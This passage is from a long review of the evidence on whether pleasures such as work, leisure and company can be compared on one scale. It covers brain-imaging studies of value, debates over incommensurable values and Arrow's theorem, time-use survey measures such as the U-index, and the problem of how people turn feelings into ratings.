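Brain scans offer evidence that does not depend on ratings alone. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Much of the work concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps it and lies above the eyes. Researchers have found that activity in these areas increases with the amount of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes.

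Smith, Hayden and colleagues (2010), in *Distinct value signals in anterior and posterior ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned people while they looked at faces of varying attractiveness and won or lost money. In a separate task, the participants could spend some of their winnings on another brief look at an attractive face. Although they made no choices during the scan, activity towards the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted how much each person valued faces relative to money. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reported similar evidence for food and money in 2011.

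The brain appears to weigh pain and reward together. *Watching our brains judge gain versus pain* (Bownds, 2009) describes a study from Ray Dolan's group at University College London in which actions led to a mixture of reward and pain. The prospect of pain weakened a brain signal that normally predicts reward.

These studies are mostly about choice, but Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues studied the feeling itself in *Population Coding of Affect Across Stimuli, Modalities and Individuals* (2014), using pictures of scenes and basic tastes. In the orbitofrontal cortex they found a pattern of activity that ran from pleasant to unpleasant and was the same for both senses. Other areas had patterns for sight alone or taste alone. The orbitofrontal pattern also let them estimate how pleasant one person found something from the brain activity of others. This study is the best neural evidence for a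 shared dimension of valence, although looking at pictures and tasting things are very different from having a friendship or a career.

More recent research still finds both shared and separate signals. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* reports both kinds of signal for sounds and images. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (2026), people followed changes in facial expressions and in language, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fitted a map with valence and arousal as its axes. That study concerned what people know about emotions, so it does not show whether their own feelings are organized the same way.

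### Why a shared signal may not be a shared scale

A brain area can respond to many valuable things without measuring their value. An attractive face and a large sum of money are both good, but they are also striking. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that studies restricted to rewards can't separate how good something is from how striking it is. Studies that include punishments can separate them, because as an electric shock gets more severe, a signal of value should fall while a signal of how striking the shock is should rise.

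Another difficulty is that the smallest region a typical scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so separate groups of cells for food and money could look like one signal. Studies of activity patterns, such as Chikazoe's, make this less likely but can't rule it out.

Even a true value signal might change its units between tasks. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports recordings from electrodes in epilepsy patients who were valuing snacks. At many sites, activity rose with the value of the snack on offer. At some other sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, it also depended on the value of snacks offered earlier. If a signal adjusts in this way to what is available, the same level of activity could stand for a good biscuit in one session and a good holiday in another. The signal would still rank options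 correctly within a session, but its levels could not be compared directly between sessions.

The meaning of the signal may also change with the task. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026), activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of accepting an option when people were about to accept it, and the value of exploring when they were about to explore. This is consistent with a general currency, but equally consistent with a signal of how far the coming choice serves the person's current goal.

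A correlation with value can appear even when the brain computes no overall value. Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden showed this with a rule by which people choose using only the attribute that differs most between the options. Suppose one meal scores 9 for size and 5 for taste, and another scores 3 and 6. The meals differ most in size, so the rule picks the larger one. Adding the scores also picks it, by 14 to 9, so a scientist who assumed that people add would find that "total value" predicted both the choice and the related brain activity. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa replied that the rule has to compare a difference in size with a difference in taste, which requires a common unit. His reply is convincing against this rule, but it wouldn't apply if people always compared the meals on taste first.

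Smith and colleagues also found that activity towards the front of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how rewarding the faces and the money were to experience, but did not predict what people would pay, while activity further back did. This may be the most important result for the question about feelings, because it suggests that the brain may have a currency for choosing that does not measure how things feel. Sripada defends only this kind of currency and sets aside its links with pleasure.

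### Choosing by the value that matters now

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is a universal currency even for choosing. They think people compare options by a covering value that depends on their goals and situation, and that there is no higher scale for comparing these covering values with each other. A person can choose sorbet over fries when thirsty and fries over sorbet when hungry without needing a rate of exchange between thirst and hunger.

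Some trade-offs remain possible on this view. If the covering value is health, running farther can make up for running more slowly, since distance and pace both contribute to health. But no amount of health makes up for a loss of companionship if the two belong to different covering values. When both matter, the person has to choose by one value or count how many values favour each option.

The sorbet example is weak evidence for either side. Cabanac's early work showed that moderate heat is pleasant to someone who is cold and unpleasant to someone who is too warm, and that food loses its appeal as people fill up. If thirst makes sorbet more pleasant, a person who always chose the greater pleasure would switch in the same way.

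The findings of Ivo Vlaev and colleagues in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (2009) are harder to reconcile with the currency view. They gave people electric shocks and let them bid money to avoid more. The bids depended heavily on how much cash people had in hand for that decision and how strong the recent shocks had been, but little on their overall wealth. If pain and money had a stable exchange rate, a little more cash in hand should hardly have changed how much people would pay for relief.

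Recent shocks may really change how the next one feels. In *The importance of context* (2013), people received the same moderately painful heat in two settings. In one, they expected something much worse, and relief made the heat pleasant. So someone who bids less to avoid a medium shock after a run of strong ones may be correctly reporting that it bothers her less. The effect of the cash is harder to explain this way, because a few extra coins don't make a shock hurt more. A defender of the common currency could say that people treated the coins as a separate budget and judged what was cheap by its size, but then their bids don't measure how bad the pain was, and researchers can't use them to put pain and other feelings on one scale.

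People also say they can't compare some options when that answer is available. Walasek and Brown cite experiments in which participants chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Participants who could answer "cannot compare" as well as "indifferent" chose "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. Without that option, researchers would have recorded many of these pairs as equal in value.

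### Arrow's theorem in one person

Walasek and Brown argue that if covering values have no common unit, a person has little use for anything beyond the order of her options on each value. "Three units better for health" can't offset "six units worse for enjoyment" when the units are unrelated. But combining rankings leads to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow found in voting. Suppose a woman ranks three ways of spending an evening, one of which is cooking dinner for friends.

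| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Dinner | Run | Work |
| Achievement | Work | Dinner | Run |
| Health | Run | Work | Dinner |

She decides to prefer whichever activity ranks higher on most of the three values. She then prefers dinner to the run (on enjoyment and achievement), the run to work (on enjoyment and health) and work to dinner (on achievement and health), so whatever she picks, she prefers something else. Giving points for each place doesn't help, because every activity comes first once, second once and last once, so they all tie.

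Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not special to majority counting. He considered rules that turn several rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. In terms of covering values, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every covering value puts one activity above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two activities depends only on how the covering values rank those two.
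- No single covering value always decides the result.

Adding up places breaks the third condition, and Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments ranked on seven attributes. The first has the best average place, 1.86, against 2.00 for the second and 2.14 for the third. If the second becomes unavailable, the third beats the first because it is better on four of the seven attributes, though neither apartment has changed. Psychologists find similar reversals in real choices, and Walasek and Brown think they are unavoidable if people choose by rank.

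A common unit would solve the woman's problem. These scores keep her three rankings and add amounts:

| | Dinner | Run | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Achievement | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Health | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 12 |

Now the run is best, dinner is second and work is last, with no cycle. But this result depends on a point of achievement being worth the same as a point of health. If achievement counts double, work comes first with 19, against 17 for the run and 16 for dinner. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the size of the differences within each ranking doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless one can also compare sizes between rankings, which Walasek and Brown deny is possible.

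The theorem doesn't imply that people constantly choose in cycles. With three covering values and three activities, there are 216 combinations of rankings, and majority counting gives a cycle in only 12 of them. A person can also avoid cycles by choosing by a single value for the evening. Walasek and Brown think people usually do this, since the goal that matters is normally clear in everyday life, and they note that there is little evidence of people losing money or health through inconsistent choices.

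### Shifting weights and how to test for them

Sripada replies that reversals count against only one kind of common currency. In standard economic theory, a utility function summarises a consistent pattern of choices, so someone whose choices are inconsistent has no utility function. The currency he defends is a quantity that the mind works out during each decision and then acts on. Working it out takes time and attention, and the result can vary.

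His example is the similarity effect. Suppose a woman is equally likely to choose dinner with friends, which is good for company, or a run, which is good for health. While she decides, her attention moves between company and health, and she chooses the first option to gain enough support. Then a friend also suggests drinks, which are about as good for company as dinner. The run still gains support when she thinks about health, but dinner and drinks both gain when she thinks about company, so they split those wins. She still chooses the run 50% of the time, but dinner falls to about 25%. The ratio between dinner and the run has changed, even though she adds up value in the same way.

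This explains the data well, but if the weight the woman gives to company relative to health shifts with her attention, the common currency has no fixed exchange rate. It can explain how she decided tonight without giving a stable number for how much dinner is worth to her. On that point, Sripada is closer to Walasek and Brown than it appears, but they still disagree about whether she computes a total at all.

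Sripada concedes that people who use shortcuts often don't compare options in a common currency. Someone who always picks the cheapest option, for example, isn't adding up values. But he argues that people learn which shortcuts work well, and that this learning uses a common currency. In support he cites experiments in which people relied more on effortful planning when the rewards were larger, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. They seem to have weighed the effort against the benefit rather than simply trying harder for bigger prizes. This argument makes the theory harder to refute, because people who don't use a common currency to choose between options may still use one to choose their method. Sripada answers that each mechanism he proposes can be tested separately and could turn out to be wrong.

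Repeated choices could help distinguish between some of these theories. A researcher could ask the woman many times to choose between two of her three evenings, and record how often she picks dinner over the run, the run over work, and work over dinner.

- If each evening has a fixed total and her choices are merely noisy, she picks the better of any two at least half the time. All three rates can't then be above 50%, because the totals would have to form a circle.
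- If her weights shift, all three can be above 50%. But on any one occasion her weights give her a consistent ranking, which can contain at most two of the three preferences. So the rates can't average more than two-thirds, provided her weights don't depend on which pair she is offered.
- If she counts how many values favour each option, all three rates can be close to 100%.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested choices between gambles against the kind of limits that shifting weights imply, and most people's choices stayed within them. This is evidence against routine counting, at least for gambles, which Walasek and Brown exclude from their theory. It isn't evidence against choosing by one covering value at a time, because a woman who used each of three values on a third of occasions would produce choice rates of exactly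 two-thirds, the same as someone whose attention shifted completely from one attribute to another.

To tell those two explanations apart, an experimenter has to control the covering value. Walasek and Brown predict that context effects would disappear if people choosing between smartphones knew that battery life mattered most. But Sripada could predict the same, because people attending only to battery life wouldn't shift their attention between attributes. A better test would use a covering value that depends on two attributes, such as enjoyment of an evening, which might depend on both the company and the food. If people know that only enjoyment counts and adding a third option still changes their preference between the first two, a change of covering value can't be the reason.

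In *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shapes. They asked people which of three rectangles had the largest area, a fixed standard that depends on height and width together. The similarity effect still appeared, along with two other standard context effects. Later experiments with different displays sometimes reversed one of them, so the effects are not automatic, but they don't require a change in what people are trying to achieve. This favours shifting attention as an explanation for at least some reversals in choice.

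A rectangle has an area however badly people judge it, but it is disputed whether an evening has a value in the same way. The barter example suggests a more direct test. An experimenter could have people trade warmth against a game, the game against money, and money against warmth, and see whether the first two rates predict the third. Cabanac tested only two motives against each other at a time, and he wrote that conflicts among three or more remained to be explored.

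## How work, leisure and company compare in measured feeling

Cabanac's volunteers rated a game and a cold room in a laboratory. To compare a morning's work with an evening with friends, researchers need many ratings from people living ordinary days, because any one evening may go badly.

In 1985, the economist Thomas Juster reported asking people how much they generally liked various activities, from 0 (dislike a great deal) to 10 (enjoy a great deal). They rated their jobs and time with their children near the top. In *National Time Accounting*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) asked 252 women in Texas a similar question and compared their answers with how much other Texan women said they had enjoyed activities the day before. Of 13 activities, child care ranked second for general liking but only ninth for enjoyment on the day. Socialising after work ranked seventh for general liking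 and first for enjoyment on the day.

The samples were small, but the gap makes sense. When a mother says how much she likes looking after her children, she draws on her beliefs about child care, including how much she thinks she ought to like it. If someone asks how she felt at five o'clock yesterday, she has to remember what happened.

### Asking about particular moments

Experience sampling barely relies on memory. A device that participants carry prompts them several times a day to record what they are doing, whom they are with and how they feel. Many researchers treat this method as the gold standard, but it is too expensive and interrupts people too often for large national samples.

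The Day Reconstruction Method, which Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues published in 2004, uses a diary. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they rate how strongly they felt each of twelve feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Most people need 45 to 75 minutes to fill in the forms. The first respondents were 909 working women in Texas.

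Respondents might guess how they must have felt, so the researchers looked for a pattern that people wouldn't guess. Experience sampling shows that tiredness falls until about noon and then rises, though most of us would expect it to climb steadily from morning to night. The Texan diaries had the same V shape.

The Princeton Affect and Time Survey is a shorter version for the telephone. In the summer of 2006, Gallup interviewed 3,982 Americans, 37% of those it tried to reach. Each person described the whole previous day. A computer then picked three episodes, and the person rated how happy, stressed, sad, interested, tired and in pain they had felt during a random fifteen minutes of each. This produced 11,781 rated episodes.

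Krueger and Arthur Stone later checked the telephone method against experience sampling, using 168 workers who did both for the same three days. For the 105 moments that both methods covered, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.41 for happiness and 0.54 for pain. When each person's ratings were averaged over all the sampled moments, the correlation rose to 0.75 for happiness and 0.86 for pain. A telephone interview the next day therefore measures how someone felt over several days fairly well, though it measures how they felt at a particular moment poorly.

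### Process benefits

Juster also supplied the theory behind these surveys. He called the satisfaction an activity gives while it lasts its "process benefit". For example, how much someone likes painting her house matters to her well-being separately from how much she likes having a freshly painted house.

Juster and two colleagues illustrated the idea with Robinson Crusoe, who can work, cook or eat. His well-being is

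U = V(work) + V(cooking) + V(eating),

where each V depends on the time he gives to that activity and on the goods he has for it. The model assumes that the benefit of each activity is independent of the time and goods he devotes to the others. Cooking can improve his eating by giving him a better meal, because the model lets anything one activity produces affect another. But it can't make eating less pleasant just by taking up his afternoon.

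Krueger and colleagues apply the same idea to episodes. If a woman works for eight hours at an average benefit of 3, cooks for an hour at 4 and eats for an hour at 5, her total is 24 + 4 + 5 = 33. This total is the area under Edgeworth's curve, and it requires ratings with equal steps and a true zero.

Exercise probably violates the assumption that feelings during one activity don't depend on other activities, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. Among people who exercised on the day studied, happiness rose as the exercise approached and declined gradually afterwards. If a run lifts a woman's mood for the next two hours, the sum counts the extra pleasure under whatever she does in those hours. The day's total is still right, but the run is undervalued. Someone who dropped the run because dinner had a higher rating might then find dinner less pleasant.

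In the discussion of Krueger's *Are We Having More Fun Yet?* (2007), the economist Christopher Sims raised a similar worry about marathon training. People may feel unhappy while they train, but they would probably not be happier overall if they stopped. Krueger replied that such activities are investments, and that the ratings capture some but not all of the returns.

*The duration of daily activities has no impact on measures* used both momentary reports and next-morning diaries, and found that how long people's activities lasted made no difference to measures of their overall well-being. That is surprising if happiness is a sum over time. But people tend to ignore how long an experience lasted when they look back on it, as they did with the cold water, so the problem may lie in the overall judgments.

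### The U-index

Krueger and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on equal steps. They count an episode as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it is negative, meaning that the highest rating for any negative feeling is above the highest for any positive one. The U-index is the share of time that people spend in such episodes. For a group of N people,

U = (1/N) × Σᵢ (Σⱼ Iᵢⱼhᵢⱼ / Σⱼ hᵢⱼ).

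Here hᵢⱼ is the length of person i's episode j, and Iᵢⱼ is 1 if that episode was unpleasant and 0 if it wasn't. The formula calculates each person's share of unpleasant time and then averages the shares.

Suppose a woman rates a two-hour dinner 5 for happy and 1 for stressed, a one-hour run 4 for happy and 3 for pain, and an hour at her parent's bedside 3 for happy and 5 for sad. Only the bedside hour is unpleasant, so her U-index for the four hours is 25%.

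Her result stays the same under any monotonic change of scale, meaning any change that keeps higher ratings higher. If we square all her ratings, the bedside hour has 9 for happy and 25 for sad, so sadness is still rated higher. Comparisons between averages of ordinal ratings can reverse under such a change. The U-index also has a true zero and a unit, because it measures time. A person whose U-index is 20% spends twice as much of her day in unpleasant episodes as someone at 10%.

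This works only if the same f applies to sadness and happiness. If the woman writes 5 for moderate sadness but gives happiness a 5 only at weddings, her bedside hour may be in the wrong category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the official American time-use survey, asked ten people whether the feeling they had rated highest was really the most intense, and all ten said yes for every episode. This suggests that people use the numbers consistently across feelings, though ten is a very small sample. But the question makes sense only if sadness and happiness can be compared in strength, which someone who feels both dread and tenderness might doubt.

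The index also doesn't reflect how bad an unpleasant episode is. An hour of faint irritation counts as much as an hour of agony, as long as the irritation is stronger than any happiness felt at the time. Krueger and colleagues compare this to the poverty rate, which counts the poor without measuring how poor they are.

The result also depends on which feelings the index includes. In the Princeton survey, the index compares one positive feeling, happiness, with stress, sadness and pain, and leaves out interest. If a woman absorbed in her work all morning rates her interest at 6, her stress at 1 and her happiness at 0, her morning counts as unpleasant.

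The U-index seems to remove the noise caused by question order. People asked about happiness first gave an average rating of 4.35, while those asked about it last gave 3.99, but the order had no detectable effect on the U-index. *How Ethnoracial Groups Spend Their Time* (2025) uses the index for 64 activities because people use different parts of the rating scale. Its data are 102,796 reports from the official survey.

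### What the Princeton survey found

The averages below come from Krueger and colleagues. The last column removes differences between people, so it shows how the same person's feelings change from one activity to another.

| | Happy | Stressed | U-index | U-index, individual differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and exercise | 5.08 | 0.84 | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Eating and drinking | 4.57 | 1.11 | 9.7% | 10.7% |
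| Relaxing and leisure | 4.34 | 1.08 | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Socialising | 4.74 | 1.21 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Child care | 4.63 | 1.76 | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Watching television | 3.91 | 1.17 | 18.1% | 15.7% |
| Housework | 3.55 | 1.46 | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Working | 3.80 | 2.37 | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Caring for adults | 3.54 | 1.89 | 33.8% | 32.0% |

The adjustment matters because different people do different things. Cheerful people may exercise more, which would make exercise look better than it is. Its U-index rises from 7.4% to 11.9% when activities are compared within the same person. Television improves from 18.1% to 15.7%, which suggests that people who watch a lot of it feel worse than average at other times too. Medical care improves most, from 29.0% to 22.6%, because people who need a doctor are often already in pain. The overall ranking changes little, with a correlation of 0.93 between the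 two sets of figures.

Caring for adults, which would include the daughter's hour at the bedside, has the highest U-index in the survey, though this is based on only 67 episodes. Even so, happiness was at least as strong as stress, sadness and pain for about two-thirds of the time spent caring for adults and nearly three-quarters of the time spent working. Both activities compare badly with others, but people don't usually report them as unpleasant.

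In the table, people were happier at work than while doing housework, yet work has the higher U-index because it is much more stressful. Which of the two feels better therefore depends on how heavily one weighs stress against happiness.

### Grouping activities by emotional profile

Krueger grouped activities by similarity instead of giving each a single score. He had a computer sort 72 activities into six groups by their average ratings on all six feelings, making the activities within each group as alike as possible. He named the groups himself.

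| Group | Examples | Happy | Stressed | Interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging leisure and spiritual activities | Exercise, parties, worship | 4.79 | 1.05 | 4.79 |
| Moderately enjoyable tasks | Using a computer, routine shopping | 4.29 | 1.18 | 4.06 |
| Neutral downtime and cooking | Television, gardening | 4.05 | 1.23 | 3.95 |
| Work-like activities | Paid work, school | 3.88 | 2.35 | 4.04 |
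| Mundane chores | Laundry, cleaning | 3.86 | 1.64 | 3.44 |
| Unpleasant personal maintenance | Medical care, homework | 3.09 | 2.92 | 3.57 |

People report almost the same happiness during chores and work-like activities, but the two fall into separate groups because people find work both more stressful and more interesting. A scale of happiness alone would not capture this difference, just as valence does not distinguish horror from disgust.

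The term "child care" covers activities that fall into different groups. Playing with children is in the same group as parties and exercise, at 5.41 for happy and 0.74 for stressed. General care of older children is in the same group as paid work, at 4.54 for happy and 1.98 for stressed.

Krueger's method still partly relies on a common unit. It measures how alike activities are by adding up the squared differences between their ratings, so a one-point difference in tiredness counts as much as a one-point difference in sadness. The number of groups is also a matter of convenience. But the grouping is fairly stable. When Krueger removed individual differences, 83% of activities, weighted by how often people did them, stayed in the same group.

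He also reports "net affect", a single score equal to the happy rating minus the average of the stressed, sad and pain ratings. He calls it controversial because it gives positive and negative emotions equal weight and adds them up.

### When stress changes the ranking

Child care and relaxing show why the weights matter. In the first table, child care is ahead on happiness, by 4.63 to 4.34, but it is also more stressful, by 1.76 to 1.08. Suppose each point of stress cancels w points of happiness. The two activities come out equal when

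4.63 − 1.76w = 4.34 − 1.08w,

so w = 0.29/0.68, or about 0.43. If stress counts for less than that, child care ranks higher. At a weight of 0.25, for example, it scores 4.19 and relaxing scores 4.07. If stress counts for more, relaxing ranks higher. At a weight of 1, it leads by 3.26 to 2.87.

The published measures disagree in the same way about child care and relaxing, even though both use the same answers from the same people. Child care scores higher on net affect, which gives stress a weight of only a third, at about 3.7 against 3.4 for relaxing. On the U-index, relaxing does better, with 13.4% of the time unpleasant against 15.6% for child care.

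Removing individual differences makes child care look better. It then averages 4.59 for happy and 1.44 for stressed, against 4.35 and 1.24 for relaxing. Relaxing therefore scores higher only if a point of stress counts for more than 1.2 points of happiness (0.24/0.20). The U-index is now also lower for child care, at 13.6% against 15.1%. Evidently, part of the stress in the original figures arose because people who look after children are more stressed than average during other activities too.

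*Emotions related to time use in financial activities* (Giménez-Nadal, Molina and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer data, using 66,947 episodes from the official American survey collected between 2010 and 2021. Child care averaged 4.97 for happy and 1.38 for stressed, and leisure averaged 4.47 and 1.01, which gives a balancing weight of about 1.35. Leisure is a broader category than relaxing, so this is not an exact replication. The ranking of financial tasks and paid work also depends on the weight. Financial tasks such as paying bills scored slightly below paid work on happiness (3.85 against 3.96) but were less stressful (1.94 against 2.34), so work ranks higher only if stress counts less than about 0.28 times as much as happiness.

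The surveys don't determine the right weight, and there may be no exact one. If any weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable, the unadjusted averages don't show whether child care or relaxing feels better, but child care scores higher on the adjusted averages at every weight in that range.

Other comparisons barely depend on how heavily stress is weighted against happiness. Socialising rated better than work on both happiness (4.74 to 3.80) and stress (1.21 to 2.37), so it ranks higher however much stress matters. Television was very slightly less stressful than socialising, but it would rank higher only if one point of stress outweighed about 20 points of happiness. These rankings do assume that a rating means much the same throughout the survey.

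### Work in a million phone responses

The largest of these studies, *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013), used experience sampling data from Mappiness, a British phone app that prompted users at random times. Users moved sliders from "not at all" to "extremely" to show how happy and how relaxed they felt, then ticked everything they were doing from a list of 40 activities. The main analysis covers 1,321,279 responses from 20,946 people with jobs, about 63 each, and compares each person's responses only with that person's other responses.

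Paid work ranked 39th of the 40 activities for happiness, above only being ill in bed. Compared with not doing the activity, intimacy and making love raised happiness by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale, exercise by 8.1, talking and socialising by 6.4 and watching television by 2.6. Working lowered it by 5.4 points and being ill in bed by 20.4. Work also ranked 39th for feeling relaxed, lowering that score by 9.3 points.

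The order of other activities depended heavily on the slider. Exercise ranked 4th for happiness but 21st for relaxation. Child care raised happiness by 4.1 points and relaxation by 1.5, while sleeping, resting and relaxing raised them by 1.1 and 6.5. Child care therefore ranks above resting only if a point of relaxation is worth less than about 0.6 points of happiness. The same problem arose in the American survey, which used a different method and measured stress instead of calm.

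Mappiness users' median household income was about double the British figure, and 66% of users were 35 or younger, compared with 29% of British adults. Bryson and MacKerron think work would, if anything, look worse in a representative sample, because richer people tend to have better jobs. That is plausible, but they also found that working lowered happiness less for users with the lowest household incomes than for those in the middle.

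Bryson and MacKerron conclude that work is a disutility, as economists have traditionally assumed, and that people need some form of payment to do it. Their figures more clearly support the weaker claim that work made users less happy than the alternatives did. Users' happiness averaged about 69 when they were not working and 61 when they were. The slider had no neutral mark, so we can't tell from a score of 61 whether working felt bad. People may need to be paid for work they enjoy if they would enjoy doing something else more.

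Stress seems to explain much of the difference. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people were equally relaxed, the drop in happiness during work shrank from about 8 points to less than 1. But feeling relaxed may itself be part of feeling good. If so, holding it constant removes part of the happiness they wanted to measure, and the result doesn't show how much of the drop stress causes.

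The setting also mattered. Compared with being at home and not working, happiness was 6.5 points lower for people working at their workplace, but only 2.9 points lower for people working at home. Working while chatting was about as pleasant as not working. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35% of employed Americans did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. An average for "work" therefore combines situations that feel different, and it may shift as more or fewer people work at home, even if work in each place remains just as pleasant as before.

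### Company

In the Princeton survey, the U-index also varied widely with the company people kept. Men's U-index was 18.3% when they were alone and 11.8% when they were with friends. For women, the figures were 21.9% and 12.8%. With co-workers it rose to about 26% for men and 28% for women, mainly because work is stressful, and it was even higher when the boss was there.

Men and women felt differently when they were with family. With their children, men had a U-index of 10.2% and women 17.7%. With their parents, the figures were 7.2% and 27.1%. When they were with their children, men spent more of the time watching television and travelling, while women spent more of it on child care and chores, which partly explains the difference. But sizeable gaps remained when Krueger and colleagues compared men and women doing the same things.

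In *Everything Is Better Together* (2025), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn asked whether some activities are better alone. They used ratings of more than 80 activities, including reading and housework, from 41,094 people in the official American survey. People rated every common activity as more enjoyable when they were interacting with someone else. Of 297 separate estimates across four years of data, only one showed less enjoyment when people were interacting.

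A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that company would improve any given hour. People mostly choose when to be with others and who to be with. Someone who reads alone because she wants quiet might enjoy her book less if a friend joined her. Someone who feels low may avoid people, which would make solitude look worse than it is.

### Averages and the next hour

In the discussion of Krueger's paper, the economist Lawrence Katz said that socialising may be more fun than television on average, but most people know "marginal" friends whose company is less fun than television. People have probably already arranged to see the friends they like best, so an extra hour of socialising may be worth less than the average hour.

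*What Does A Good Day Look Like?* (2025) relates the time Americans spent on more than 100 activities in 2013 and 2021 to whether they called the day typical or better than typical. Socialising was among the activities most strongly linked to good days, but time beyond the first two hours made no further difference. Working for up to six hours had no connection with how people rated the day, but past six hours the chance of a good day fell sharply.

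These are correlations, and long working days may differ from short ones in other ways, such as being closer to a deadline. The correlations are compatible with Juster's model, in which an activity's benefit can depend on how long it lasts, and they are evidence against valuing extra hours of an activity by multiplying them by its average rating.

Feelings also vary a great deal within each activity. Krueger and colleagues found that what people were doing explains only a small share of the differences in how they felt. The surveys record a meal at McDonald's and one at the French Laundry, a celebrated restaurant in California, simply as eating. A woman choosing between a film at home and drinks with a tiresome acquaintance therefore learns little from socialising having a lower U-index than television.

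## Whether the same rating means the same feeling

Comparisons between activities in these surveys assume that a happiness rating of 5 at work stands for the same feeling as a 5 at a party. But people may turn feelings into numbers differently in the two places. The economist Andrew Oswald calls the way a person does this their reporting function. In an example published by the World Economic Forum (2014), someone calls herself "pretty happy" when her happiness is between 60 and 80 on some inner scale, and "very happy" when it is above 80. If she lowers the upper cut-off to 70 at the office, "very happy" describes a weaker feeling there. Even if her cut-offs never move, they may be unevenly spaced, so that going from 5 to 6 takes a bigger change in feeling than going from 2 to 3.

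### Judging each activity by its own standard

Interviewers for the official American time-use survey ask people how happy they felt during an activity, from 0 (not happy at all) to 6 (very happy). *The Measure Matters* reproduces the wording. The interviewers don't say what to compare the activity with, so people may judge each activity against others of its kind.

Suppose that actual pleasantness runs from 0 to 100, and that a woman's working hours fall between 0 and 60 and her parties between 40 and 100. If she spreads her ratings, from 0 to 6, evenly over each range, a 6 at work stands for 60 and a 3 at a party stands for 70, so the party was more pleasant even though she gave it half the rating.

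People can't be judging each activity only against how it usually feels. If they were, all activities would have about the same average rating, but in the Princeton survey socialising had a much higher average than work. If people partly adjust their standards to each activity, the true gap between socialising and work is wider than the surveys suggest. This assumes that people's standards match how activities usually feel. Someone who expects every holiday to be wonderful may mark down one that was merely good. Such standards could reverse a close comparison, such as child care against relaxing, but they would have to differ a great deal to put work ahead of socialising.

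Expectations can also change the feeling itself, as they did for the people who found moderate heat pleasant because they had expected worse. A disappointing party may really be less enjoyable, in which case the low rating is accurate. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether disappointment made the woman enjoy her evening less or only made her rate it lower.

Comparing each person only with herself, as Bryson and MacKerron did, removes much of the problem of differences between people, because someone who gives low ratings to everything will still rate the better activity higher. But it doesn't help if her standard changes from one activity to the next, or if she uses only a few points on the scale, a habit that Barrington-Leigh (2024) found to be related to education and, less strongly, to income. Someone who answers only 0, 5 or 10 will give the same number to many unequal feelings.

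### When the steps are unequal

Now suppose the woman's standard stays fixed, but a one-point difference in her ratings doesn't always stand for the same difference in feeling. On a scale from 1 to 7, she rates Monday's two episodes 5 and 5, and Tuesday's 2 and 7. Monday has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if her true feeling grows as the square of her rating, Monday averages 25 and Tuesday averages (4 + 49)/2 = 26.5, so Tuesday was better.

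A milder distortion would also reverse the order of the two days. Compared with Monday, Tuesday gains two steps above 5 and loses three between 2 and 5, so each upper step only has to be more than one and a half times as large as each lower one.

Some comparisons can't reverse, however unequal the steps. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives a test for this. For two activities, it amounts to comparing the share of each activity's episodes rated at or above each point on the scale. If one activity's share is at least as large at every point, and larger at some point, its average is higher under any spacing. Monday and Tuesday fail the test, because more of Monday's episodes reach 5 and more of Tuesday's reach 7. Testing work against socialising requires the whole spread of ratings for each, not just the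 averages. The U-index avoids the problem of unequal steps by using only the order of the ratings within an episode.

### Bond and Lang's argument

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that even a comparison that passes this test may not be safe. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and each answer covers a range of feeling. Economists often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and use the share of people giving each answer to work out the curve's centre and spread. Bond and Lang give this example:

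| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier however we space the three answers. If the lower cut-off between answers is 0 and the upper one is 1, the bell curves that fit these figures have averages of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, and standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.68. Because B's curve is wider, the least happy 13% of B are unhappier than the least happy 13% of A.

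If happiness is ordinal, as Bond and Lang hold, a researcher may re-space the inner scale in any way that keeps the order. One way is to replace each level x with −e^(−cx), which stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

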